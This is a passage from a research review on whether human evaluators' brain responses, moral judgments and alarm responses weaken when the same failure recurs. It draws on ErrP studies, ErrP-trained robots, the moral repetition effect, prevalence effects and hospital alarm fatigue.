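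In the 19 people analysed, failures by the 90% algorithms evoked an average oPe of 6.29 microvolts, and failures by the 60% algorithms evoked 3.61. The response to correct choices rose from 0.20 microvolts for the more reliable algorithms to 1.23 for the less reliable ones. Both changes are in the direction that the surprise calculation predicts. The gap between failure and success therefore fell by about 61%, from 6.09 microvolts to 2.38. An evaluator's brain would distinguish failures from correct choices much less clearly for the less reliable algorithms, which most needed correcting.

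The oERN was larger for failures than for successes but did not differ reliably between the algorithms. De Visser and colleagues suggest that this small signal may have been too noisy to reveal a difference. They had also told participants that top programmers wrote some of the algorithms and poor programmers wrote the others. These descriptions had no reliable effect on the oERN or the oPe, and after the first round participants' trust ratings mostly followed actual performance. Failures tended to evoke a larger oPe when the participant trusted the algorithm more. An observer who has stopped trusting an algorithm may therefore react less to its failures.

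Habituation, rather than expectation, could explain the smaller oPe. More repetitions and shorter gaps between them can both deepen habituation, and the 60% algorithms' failures had both. By the end of the experiment, each participant had seen about 192 failures by each 60% algorithm but only 48 by each 90% one. At roughly 1.6 seconds per choice, a 60% algorithm failed about every 4 seconds and a 90% one about every 16 seconds. Comparing the first 48 failures of each algorithm would at least equalise the number of repetitions.

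The three rounds show roughly how the response changed over time. The average oPe to failures was 5.56 microvolts in the first round, 4.37 in the second and 4.92 in the third. The initial drop of about 21% was statistically reliable, but the difference between the first and third rounds was not. A habituating response would be more likely to keep falling or level off than to rise again. But participants watched the other algorithms and did the task themselves between rounds, so the response had a chance to recover. The oERN did not change reliably across the rounds.

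Two smaller experiments, both described by Chavarriaga and colleagues, had similar results. In one, by Ferrez and Millán, a cursor moved the wrong way half the time. In the other, by Chavarriaga and Millán, the error rate was 40%. In both, the ErrPs had much the same shape as at lower error rates but were smaller. Only the second experiment involved pure observation. In the first, participants gave the cursor commands, and the errors occurred when the machine misread them. The experiments had only five and six participants, so they provide little evidence about the size of the reduction.

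### Error signals that survive frequent failure

If the brain produced the error signal only because failures are rare, the signal should disappear or reverse when failures outnumber successes. Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni (2018) tested this in virtual reality in *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures*. Participants watched a virtual arm that appeared to be attached to their own shoulder reach for a glass 100 times in about 20 minutes and miss it 70 times.

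Pezzetta's doctoral thesis, *Electrocortical underpinnings of error monitoring in health and pathology*, reports that the voltage in the oERN's time window was lower after failures (1.76 microvolts) than after successes (3.54) in the 23 people analysed. This is the normal direction for an error signal. Theta activity, a slow rhythm over the front of the head that tends to increase after errors, rose by 7% after failures and fell by 8% after successes. If these early signals reflected only how surprising the outcome was, they should have been stronger after successes, which were rarer. They must therefore respond at least partly to the failure itself.

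The oPe did not distinguish failures (5.48 microvolts) from successes (5.22). The response to failures may have fallen. Pezzetta proposes instead that the response to successes rose to a similar level, because the rare successes evoked a P300, a positive wave that follows rare and relevant events and looks much like the oPe. The participants never saw an arm that failed rarely, so the experiment can't show which response changed. The studies of repeated faces have the same problem.

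Of these experiments, this one perhaps comes closest to a recurring failure, because the arm missed the glass with exactly the same movement all 70 times. But the averages covered the whole session, and such an average can still show a response that has mostly disappeared by the end. In the earlier decay example, the reviewer's reaction fell from 100 towards a floor of 20, and it would average about 26 over 70 failures. An EEG researcher would correctly report a response, even though it had lost four-fifths of its strength.

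The participants also saw the arm as if it were their own, which is unusual for an observed agent. Those who felt more in control of it tended to show a stronger oERN when it missed (a correlation of 0.50). The participants may therefore have been responding partly to an error that felt like their own, which would make their response weaker evidence of how people react when someone else fails.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2015), in *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency*, found a less robust signal. Their 24 participants watched the choices of a simulated partner, presented as a person in another room, who was wrong either 50% or 80% of the time. Along the middle of the scalp, errors evoked a larger oERN than correct choices at the 50% rate (−2.63 against −2.07 microvolts) but not at the 80% rate. Over the right front of the head, errors evoked a larger response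 than correct choices when the two rates were combined, though the effect was weaker at 80%.

The result at 50% can't be due to rarity, because right and wrong choices were equally common. At 80%, the error might still have increased the response to wrong choices while surprise increased the response to the rare correct ones, leaving little difference between them. That would reconcile these results with the surprise theory and still leave some role for the error itself. But the evidence is thin, because the midline effect at 50% only just reached significance, and Pezzetta cites two other experiments with equal numbers of right and wrong actions that found no oERN.

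Wang and colleagues' participants kept noticing the errors. They reported their partner's performance correctly 95% of the time when the partner's error rate was 80%, and 93% of the time when it was 50%. They also responded more slowly on their own next turn after seeing an error than after seeing a correct choice, by 10 milliseconds at the 50% rate and 20 at the 80% rate, although most of the increase came from faster responses after the rare correct choices. So a weak oERN doesn't by itself show that an evaluator has missed a failure, at least when the failure is obvious and the evaluator has to report on it.

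### Stability across sessions

Chavarriaga and colleagues report that decoders, programs trained to recognise a person's ErrPs, worked as well several months later as when researchers first calibrated them. This suggests that the equipment is reliable and that a person's brain responses are stable over time. It is weaker evidence against habituation, because a response that faded during the first session could have recovered in the months between.

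*Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* (Yasuhara and Nambu, 2025) compared sessions on the same day. Participants tried to move a cursor by imagining clenching one hand, and in 30% of trials the computer sent it the wrong way regardless of their brain activity. Thirteen of the people analysed did the same version of the task at the start and at the end, with two harder versions in between.

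By the last session, the ERN after wrong movements peaked at 196 milliseconds instead of 224. Its amplitude shrank by about 20%, from −4.49 to −3.60 microvolts. This change was not statistically significant, but with only 13 people, the study could easily have missed a real decline of that size. Yasuhara and Nambu attribute the earlier peak to habituation, meaning familiarity with the interface, but an earlier peak does not show that the response weakened.

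Decoding accuracy was 68.6% in the first session and 69.6% in the last. If each session had its own decoder, as seems likely, the decoder could have adapted to a weaker signal, so these figures do not show how well the first session's decoder would have worked in the last. A decoder can also lose accuracy when the average response seems stable. When participants also had to balance a heavy ball on a board, their average error-related potentials did not change reliably, but a decoder trained on the simple task was only 60.7% accurate, compared with 67.6% on the simple task itself.

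### What a test of recurrence would need

These experiments vary how often an agent fails or how long the observer has been taking part, not whether a particular mistake recurs. In some of them the same kind of failure recurred many times, but only because the task allowed one way to fail. The observers' response to the familiar mistake therefore couldn't be compared with their response to a different one.

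A better experiment would keep an agent's overall error rate constant while one mistake recurred and others appeared only once. Researchers could then compare the response to the recurring mistake's twentieth occurrence with the response to a new mistake a few seconds later. If only the recurring mistake evoked a weaker response, neither tiredness nor a general expectation that the agent would fail could explain the difference. The mistakes would have to be equally serious and equally easy to see, and the one that recurs for half of the participants should be the new one for the other half.

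The observers would also need some power to correct the agent. Pezzetta suggests that the oPe may have shown no difference partly because participants could do nothing about the arm's failures. A reviewer who can reject faulty code has more reason to stay engaged than someone watching a virtual arm miss a glass. It is unknown whether greater engagement would keep the ErrP from fading, but counting tones reduced the decline of the skin response without stopping it.

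### Training a robot on its observer's ErrPs

A machine can respond to an ErrP by undoing the action that provoked it or by learning to avoid that action in future. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferrez and Millán in which a decoder returned a cursor to its previous position whenever it detected an ErrP. Errors in reading two participants' commands fell from about 30% to under 9%. Learning is more ambitious, because the learner's later behaviour depends on every ErrP the decoder detects or misses.

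Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, showed that people can teach a device through their brain's error signals. Twelve participants watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one try to reach a target. The participants knew where the target was, but the device had no access to its location. To train the decoder that detected the error signals, each person first watched around 350 movements, of which about 20% went the wrong way. This took 25 minutes on average.

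The device then started again with random movements. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. After each movement, the decoder judged from the EEG whether the participant had seen an error, and the learning program used that judgment as its reward. A movement that provoked an ErrP therefore became less likely from the same position. Within 100 movements, the devices reached the target about 12 or 13 times on average, compared with about twice for a device that moved at random.

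The decoders judged movements correctly 73.8% of the time for the cursor, 72.5% for the simulated arm and 74.3% for the real one. This was accurate enough because wrong rewards tend to average out over many movements as long as the decoder does better than chance. Participants could also teach the arms to reach targets in directions the decoder had not been trained on, without retraining it.

The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same as the devices improved and made fewer errors. At the start, roughly half of the cursor's random movements went the wrong way, far more than the 20% in most of the decoder's training. This is some of the best evidence against a large effect of failure rate on a working decoder. But the devices learned quickly, so the period of frequent failure was short. Participants mostly saw failures become rarer, unlike people watching a learner that keeps making the same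 mistake.

Other systems also train the decoder on rare errors. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, a robot learns what a person's hand gestures mean from that person's ErrPs, using a decoder trained on a simulated robot that made the wrong movement 11% of the time. According to *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, a robot in such a system receives negative feedback for a correct action if the decoder wrongly detects an ErrP. If the decoder misses an ErrP after a wrong action, the robot receives positive feedback, because the system treats the absence of an ErrP as approval.

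Two systems from 2025 tackled harder tasks with decoders trained beforehand. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects around it. Their decoder estimated the probability p that the person had perceived an error, and the robot received a reward of 1 − p, combined with rewards or penalties for events such as success and collision. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts on average. An arm trained with only a reward for success and a penalty for collisions never succeeded, and one with a detailed hand-written reward reached 54%.

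*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that a decoder trained in advance also sped up learning in a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach past obstacles. How much it helped depended on how heavily the researchers weighted the brain signal against the other rewards. For the brain signal, Kim and colleagues replayed EEG from an existing dataset in which 12 people had observed a different robot. Because no one was watching this arm, the simulated evaluator could not get used to its repeated mistakes.

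These methods have been tested little in the conditions where habituation would matter most. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* reviewed 13 studies, all done in laboratories. Someone supervising a robot for a whole working day might see the same failure far more often than a participant in a laboratory study, with little to renew their interest in it.

### What a fading ErrP could do to a fixed decoder

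A rough calculation shows how much a weaker ErrP could affect a robot's training. It combines the decoding accuracy from Iturrate and colleagues with the voltages from de Visser and colleagues. The two studies tested different people on different tasks, so the result is only an illustration.

Suppose a decoder uses only the oPe's voltage, reporting an error whenever it exceeds a threshold, and that the voltages for failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width. We set the threshold on a 90% algorithm so that the decoder detects 74% of failures and wrongly flags 26% of successes. Its d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, is then about 1.29.

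For that algorithm, the averages were 6.29 and 0.20 microvolts. The gap of 6.09 microvolts must equal 1.29 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 4.73 microvolts. Since the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, the threshold lies halfway between the averages, at about 3.25 microvolts.

Now the same person watches a 60% algorithm, with the decoder unchanged. The error signal averages 3.61 microvolts after failures, barely above the threshold, so the decoder detects only 53% of them. After successes, the signal averages 1.23 microvolts, closer to the threshold than before, so the decoder wrongly flags 33.5% of successes as failures.

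| Algorithm and threshold | Failures detected | Successes wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, original threshold | 74% | 26% | 1.29 |
| 60% correct, original threshold | 53% | 33.5% | 0.50 |
| 60% correct, threshold reset halfway | 60% | 40% | 0.50 |

In 100 choices, the algorithm that is right 60% of the time makes 40 mistakes. The decoder would miss about 19 of them, compared with about 10 if it still detected 74%, and each miss would count as approval. The algorithm would therefore get less useful feedback because it fails more, though this doesn't settle whether a learner could benefit from that.

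A real decoder would probably lose less. It uses several electrodes and a longer stretch of the recording, so it can draw on earlier parts of the ErrP, including the oERN, in which de Visser and colleagues found no reliable weakening. The steady accuracy of Iturrate and colleagues' decoders also suggests that the calculation exaggerates the loss. The calculation compares algorithms with different failure rates, so it can't show how much the response to one recurring mistake would fade.

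Recalibrating the decoder would not fully solve the problem, because the averages are closer together than before and moving the threshold does not change that. Kim and colleagues keep their decoder fixed during training but allow for occasional updates. In this example, an update that moved the threshold halfway between the new averages would raise detection to 60%, but would also wrongly flag 40% of successes.

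## How severely people judge a failure they have seen before

An evaluator's brain can respond less to a failure while the evaluator's opinion of it stays the same. In Vance and colleagues' phone experiment, people installed apps that had permission to delete their photos, yet still rated that permission as highly worrying. Psychologists have tested more directly whether opinions soften too, mostly using news of wrongdoing. For example, participants read about a cosmetics company that harms animals and later rate how unethical its behaviour was.

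### The moral repetition effect

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants and 73,265 observations. People rated business misconduct, the sharing of fake news and everyday offences as less unethical if they had already read an identical description. They also thought the offences deserved less punishment, and that judgment is closer to an oversight signal than a rating of ethics is.

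In those experiments, the readings and the final rating were only minutes apart. Habituated responses tend to recover with time, so the effect might not have appeared outside the laboratory. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested this with 607 adults in the United States in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. They texted each person five headlines a day for 15 days and paid them to reply with a rating of how interesting each headline was. On day 16, participants rated 16 headlines about corporate wrongdoing on a scale from 0 to 100. Eight were new, and the other eight had each been texted to them between one and 15 times.

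Participants gave the repeated wrongdoings an average unethicality rating of 79.40 and the new ones 80.85. Using a statistical model, Pillai and colleagues estimated the difference at 1.43 points, about half of what Effron had found in the laboratory with similar headlines. Only three of the 607 participants guessed that the study was about exposure and moral judgment, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

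Each further view lowered the rating by less. In the fitted model, the rating after n views is 0.80 × ln(n) points below the rating at first sight, where ln is the natural logarithm. The drop is about 0.6 points by the second view and 2.2 by the sixteenth. Unlike the exponential curve, the logarithmic curve has no floor, but it flattens so much that a ten-point drop would take about 270,000 views. The experiment stopped at 16 views, so the equation may well be wrong long before that.

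One of Effron's experiments found that ratings fell between the first and second readings but not between the second and sixth. Pillai and colleagues suggest that the effect of later readings was too small to detect. Their own curve doesn't support this very well, because it predicts a fall of 0.55 points from the first reading to the second and a larger fall of 0.88 points over the next four readings. An experiment that could detect the smaller fall should have had a better chance of detecting the larger one. Either the experiment missed the later fall by chance, or judgments level off sooner when the readings are only minutes apart.

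### Less anger, milder verdicts

Effron proposes that people judge wrongdoing partly by how angry it makes them, and that repetition dulls the anger. When Pillai and colleagues asked about anger as well as ethics, people reported less anger about the repeated headlines, and those who felt less angry judged the behaviour less harshly. Reduced anger accounted for 0.97 of the 1.43 points. The sense that repeated wrongdoing is less unusual, and therefore more acceptable, accounted for another 0.25.

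Those figures come from correlations between ratings that each person gave in a single survey, so someone who had already judged an act less serious might have reported less anger as a result. Effron's laboratory experiments provide better evidence, because telling participants to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion eliminated the effect. A reviewer who grades mistakes against a written definition of severity might therefore soften less than one who goes by how bad a mistake feels, though neither paper tested a written scale.

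Repetition made participants slightly less bothered by the wrongdoing in the headlines, but also slightly more convinced that it had happened. They gave repeated headlines an average of 51.12 out of 100 for truth and new ones 47.33, though all the rated headlines were false.

### Hearing about it from several sources

A reviewer who hears about one serious mistake from a customer, a manager and a colleague is hearing it repeatedly, but is also learning that other people care about it. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, propose that repetition dulls people's feelings and so softens their judgment, while reports from several sources make the act seem notorious and so harden it. They tested this in five experiments with 3,939 people.

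Dulled feelings usually outweighed notoriety, so people judged repeated wrongdoings less harshly than new ones. In one experiment, in the online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, each wrongdoing had three headlines, which participants believed came from different news outlets. The 1,003 participants rated the unethicality of repeated wrongdoings at 68.65 on average and new ones at 70.52. In another experiment, with 807 people, different social media users appeared to share an identical headline, and the averages were 72.58 for repeated wrongdoings and 75.67 for new ones. The drop was smaller in the first experiment, perhaps because varied headlines slow the decline, as varied warnings did, or because coverage by several outlets is a stronger sign of notoriety than a few posts. The experiments differ in both respects, so we can't tell which explanation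 is right.

Brady and Effron then gave participants a stronger sign of notoriety by telling them that each repeated wrongdoing had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Participants still felt less strongly about the repeated wrongdoings, but they no longer judged them more leniently. An evaluator can therefore judge a failure as severely as before even when their emotional reaction has weakened, provided they have another reason to think the failure matters.

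Imagined accountability didn't help in the same way. Half the participants in the social media experiment imagined that their ratings would be public, which Brady and Effron expected to weaken or remove the effect. Instead, repetition lowered the ratings by 3.92 points in that group and by 2.25 in the group with private ratings. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and a real audience may affect ratings differently.

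All these effects are small, and a rough calculation suggests they would change few decisions. In the news-outlet experiment, a person's rating of a particular headline varied around the model's prediction with a standard deviation of about 25 points. Suppose an evaluator objects whenever the rating exceeds a fixed threshold, and the ratings follow a bell curve. A fall of 1.87 points would then change the verdict in at most 3 cases out of 100, a maximum reached only if the threshold is in the middle of the ratings. For the social media experiment, the maximum is about 5 in 100. The effect would almost never lead an evaluator to accept a failure rated far above the threshold. If the reviewer of the junior colleague's code has gone from objecting every time to approving, moral repetition can only be a small part of the explanation.

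### Misconduct that gets worse gradually

A failure can also grow a little each time it recurs. Normalization of deviance concerns how this happens in organisations, but individual judges' standards might also drift. The best-known experiments on this question are in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009).

In the first of these, 76 participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone's estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, with a small chance of a $5 penalty if it was too far off. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. In the last six rounds, both groups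 saw the same inflated estimates. The published approval rates were 52% for the gradual group and 24% for the other, and in a second experiment they were 43% and 12%.

The figures for the sudden jump may be even more relevant to recurring failures, because participants saw the same overstatement six times in a row. Approvals reportedly rose from 3% in the first of those rounds to 37% in the last. Gino and Bazerman suggested that participants had either adapted to the inflated estimates or begun to doubt their own judgment.

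However, these results are no longer usable as evidence. According to the Many Co-Authors page on *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. Bazerman never had the raw data and lacks the data needed to reproduce the results. In February 2025 he wrote there that a direct replication of one representative experiment had failed to confirm the original, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. According to the Atlantic article *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, an internal Harvard report concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers. The penny-jar paper was not one of them, and Gino has denied wrongdoing.

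The paper also contains an error that is much less serious than the failed replication and the missing data. Its statistical test for the second experiment uses a total of 200 decisions, but 74 participants made two decisions each, or 148 in total. The test gives exactly the reported result, 24.10, if 43% and 12% are treated as counts out of 100. With 148 decisions, the result would be about 18, which is still highly significant, so this error alone would not overturn the finding.

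Other research offers little support for a slippery slope. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues (2020) found that auditors evaluating financial executives' decisions did not react to whether there had been a slippery slope, though they did see a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) found in four experiments that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had worked up to it through minor acts. That result is about wrongdoers, though, and evaluators might still overlook misconduct that worsens gradually. The claim that individual evaluators accept gradual misconduct more readily than abrupt misconduct is plausible, but no reliable experiment supports it yet.

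### Common failures are easier to find

So far, repetition has made evaluators more lenient or left them unchanged. But research on visual search gives a reason to expect people to notice failures more often when failures are common. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of displays did.

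Baddeley and Colquhoun's vigilance results show the same pattern. In visual search, people who rarely find anything also give up sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of the misses were hasty key presses, because most disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Wolfe's group found that rare targets also caused many misses in a harder task with simulated baggage X-rays. They attributed most of the effect to a stricter criterion for reporting a target, not to a loss of sensitivity.

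A reviewer who finds a missing input check every week should get better at spotting such omissions. Partly for this reason, some safeguards use seeded failures, which are known errors inserted on purpose so that failures don't become too rare. The same effect is a reason to doubt that recurrence always weakens oversight.

### What counts as a failure can change

Someone who finds a flaw must still decide whether it counts as a failure. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people a long series of dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They still did so when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to be consistent.

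The same thing happened with threatening faces and with research proposals, which participants approved or rejected as if they were on an ethics committee. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected ambiguous proposals that they would have approved before. Levari and colleagues also reversed the dot experiment, and when blue dots became more common, participants called fewer borderline dots blue. If evaluators treat failures this way, someone who sees many bad ones will let more borderline ones through.

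This seems to contradict Wolfe's results. When targets were common, people needed less evidence to report one in the search experiments but more in the dot experiments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the crucial difference was whether people were told after each answer if it was right. As targets became rare, people who got feedback became more reluctant to report one, as in Wolfe's task, while people who got no feedback became more willing, as in Levari's.

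A code reviewer may learn quickly whether a check is missing, because a colleague can confirm it in a minute. The reviewer may wait months to learn whether the flaw was serious enough to block a release, or may never find out. The reviewer could therefore become quicker to spot the flaw but slower to treat it as a reason for rejection. No one has tested whether both changes occur together, but signal detection theory does not rule it out.

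### Noticing more and objecting less

Suppose a reviewer first decides whether something in the code looks wrong and, if it does, then decides whether it is serious enough to reject the code. Sensitivity, measured by d′, stays at 2 for both decisions, so the reviewer never gets worse at telling faulty code from sound code or serious flaws from harmless ones. Only the two criteria change. All the values are invented for illustration.

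| | When failures are rare | When failures are common |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion for noticing a flaw | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Serious failures noticed | 69% | 93% |
| Criterion for calling a flaw serious | 0 | 1 |
| Noticed failures that lead to rejection | 84% | 50% |
| All serious failures rejected | 58% | 47% |

When failures are common, this reviewer notices 93% of them but rejects fewer than before. Training the reviewer to spot flaws would therefore not help much. A manager who saw only the rejections might still suggest it, thinking the reviewer had stopped paying attention. Asking the reviewer to list everything that looked odd, separately from the decision to approve, would reveal the failures they notice but don't reject.

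The result depends heavily on how far the second criterion moves. It moves by a full standard deviation in this example, but with any shift smaller than about 0.7, the reviewer would still reject more failures overall because they notice more of them. The moral repetition effect is equivalent to only about 0.1 standard deviations in Brady and Effron's two supplementary experiments, which is far too small to cancel that improvement. A shift in the category might be large enough to cancel it for borderline failures, but Levari's experiments don't suggest that people stop recognising clear ones.

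Comparing judgments of cases the evaluator has seen before with judgments of new ones separates habituation from a general shift in standards. It also separates moral repetition from a changing category. A changed category should affect judgments of borderline cases whether or not the evaluator has seen them before, but Pillai and colleagues' participants judged headlines they had already read less harshly than new ones.

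### One event described many times

The moral repetition experiments hold the amount of wrongdoing constant. Someone who reads the headline about the cosmetics company 16 times is reading about the same harm to animals each time, so the repetition gives them no new reason to condemn it. When the junior colleague leaves out the check for the sixteenth time, the software has a new hole and the colleague has ignored another correction. Many people would judge the sixteenth mistake more harshly than the first for that reason, and the experiments don't test this.

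Pillai and colleagues expected the effect to persist when people read different descriptions of the same wrongdoing. Brady and Effron's experiment gives some support for this because it used three headlines for each wrongdoing, though all three reported the same event.

Real recurrence could also make people more lenient than repeated headlines do. Rereading a headline is weak evidence that the behaviour is common, yet it still made the wrongdoing seem less unusual. A colleague who makes the same mistake every week gives the reviewer much stronger evidence that it is normal, so this effect, the smaller of the two routes in Pillai and colleagues' analysis, might matter more. It is unknown whether it would outweigh the added harm and the ignored corrections.

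Levari's research proposals are closer to recurring failures in one way, because participants had to approve or reject each one as a new case. But the proposals did not come from one applicant who kept making the same mistake, and no one had ignored participants' earlier rejections. A modest change to the text-message experiment would fill much of the gap. Researchers could send one group 15 reports of a single offence and another group reports of 15 separate offences by the same company, then ask both groups how severely they would punish the next offence.

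## Alarms that stop being answered

An evaluator may still consider a failure serious but not act on it. The best-measured examples come from hospitals, where nurses and doctors receive far more alarms than they can answer. Alarm fatigue means slower or less frequent responses to alarms among people who receive many. The term describes an outcome, and habituation is only one possible cause.

### From an event to a response

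When a child's blood oxygen falls, a sensor on the child's finger registers the drop, and a bedside monitor sounds an alarm if the reading is below a limit that staff have set. A nurse then has to notice the alarm, decide what it means and go to the child.

Repeated alarms weaken the sensor or the monitor only if people respond by changing the equipment, which they sometimes do. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* describes cases in which staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. When an alarm does sound, a nurse may not notice it because of habituation, may ignore it after learning that such alarms are usually false, or may be too busy with another patient to leave. All three cases look the same in the record, as an unanswered alarm.

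Most hospital alarms don't need an answer. An international standard quoted in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* defines an alarm as actionable if someone has to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. The paper reports that under 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

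Better sensors would solve only part of this problem, because real emergencies are rare. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. A monitor might check patients 100,000 times, with an emergency under way in 100 of those checks. If it detects 99% of the emergencies and sounds falsely in 1% of the other checks, it produces 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are true. Researchers call this percentage the positive predictive value, but we call it "reliability" here.

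### Slower responses at the bedside

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms in one hospital's paediatric intensive care unit and on a paediatric ward. According to *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), they recorded 5,070 alarms in 210 hours of monitoring, or about 24 an hour. In intensive care, 13% of the alarms were actionable, compared with 1% on the ward. In both places, nurses responded more slowly when there had been more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

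Habituation would produce this result, but so would a heavier workload, since a nurse who has just had many alarms may have more to do. A run of non-actionable alarms is also good evidence that the next one will be too, so the nurses may have learned to expect that rather than habituated.

The review found only one other study that compared response times with the number of alarms. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) found that nurses took an average of 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. They found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms in particular. If distrust had caused the delay, false alarms should have mattered most, so this result points more towards workload or habituation. The evidence is weak, though, because the study covered only 710 alarms and the difference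 was barely significant (p = 0.046).

Bonafide's group later filmed 100 children and the 38 nurses who cared for them, for 551 hours in total. Livernois reports in *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, about one in 235. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. If that compounds, a response takes about three times as long after eight hours. Nurses with a year's experience or less responded in 4.4 minutes, and the others in 8.8. The researchers concluded that long-term exposure to non-actionable alarms may matter more than recent exposure. The gap between newer and more experienced nurses fits this conclusion, but newer nurses might also be more cautious, or worse at telling which alarms they can safely leave.

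The nurses reached patients with alarms for potentially fatal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that the average response to actionable alarms took less than a minute, and concludes that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. There were only 50 actionable alarms, so the average could hide a few dangerously slow responses. Nurses also responded faster if they had already answered an alarm from the same patient, whereas habituation to that patient's alarms should have made them slower.

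### When ignoring an alarm is rational

The main objection to treating these results as habituation is that ignoring alarms can be sensible. If most alarms are false and answering them takes time, someone who answers every alarm will neglect other work. A simple rule describes when an answer is worthwhile:

respond if p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is true, L is the loss if a real event gets no response, and C is the cost of responding. Suppose L is 100 and C is 4. Ignoring an alarm with a 5% chance of being true has an expected loss of 5, so a response is justified. At 2%, the expected loss is 2, so a response isn't justified. The break-even value of p is C divided by L, or 4%.

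In the hospital that Bonafide's group filmed, a nurse who knew only that one in 235 alarms was actionable should have answered an alarm if missing an actionable event was more than 235 times as bad as a needless trip. Missing a stopped heart may well be that bad, though missing a brief dip in oxygen may not be. But nurses also know the patient and the type of alarm, so the chance that an alarm is actionable might be far above 4% for one alarm and close to zero for the next.

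A high false alarm rate therefore doesn't make it rational to ignore a warning when the loss is large enough. *Cry Wolf Effect?* reports that 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so a warning has a 25% chance of being true. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 4, this chance is more than six times the break-even probability of 4%.

In laboratory experiments, people's responses to alarms depend on how reliable the alarms are. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that participants in Getty and colleagues' experiment responded quickly to warnings that were true at least 39% of the time, but slowly when only 25% were true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the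 time. About 90% of their participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, while about 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. With 100 alarms, 25 of them true, and the same loss and cost as before, answering all of them costs 400. Answering 25 at random costs 100 but misses about 19 true events, for a total of about 1,975. Under the rule, alarms with the same probability all get the same response, so a person who answers some and ignores others at random can't be following it. Some of the decline in answered alarms may therefore be a mistake even when people have judged the alarms' reliability correctly.

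Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied how warnings lose credibility after false alarms, which he called the false-alarm effect. In the experiments, three successive warnings preceded the threat of an electric shock. Participants had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted immediately after the first warning. Breznitz then restricted their time to decide, because he thought the timing of the decision might explain how fear and protective behaviour are related.

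A false alarm can change what someone believes about the next threat as well as how strongly they react to it, so the false-alarm effect is not necessarily habituation. Another of Breznitz's experiments tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. This could help distinguish changed beliefs from habituation, because an explanation can correct a belief but would not obviously revive a habituated response.

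### A failure that is real every time

Most alarm research concerns repeated false alarms, whereas a recurring failure is real each time. If the reviewer's software correctly flags the junior colleague's missing input check, p is close to 1. With a loss of 100 and a cost of 4, the rule strongly favours objecting, however many times the colleague has made the mistake, so habituation predicts a decline in objections where the rational account predicts none. The hospital results are a poor guide to how fast an evaluator would stop responding to true failures, because some or all of the decline in hospitals may come from learning that alarms are unreliable.

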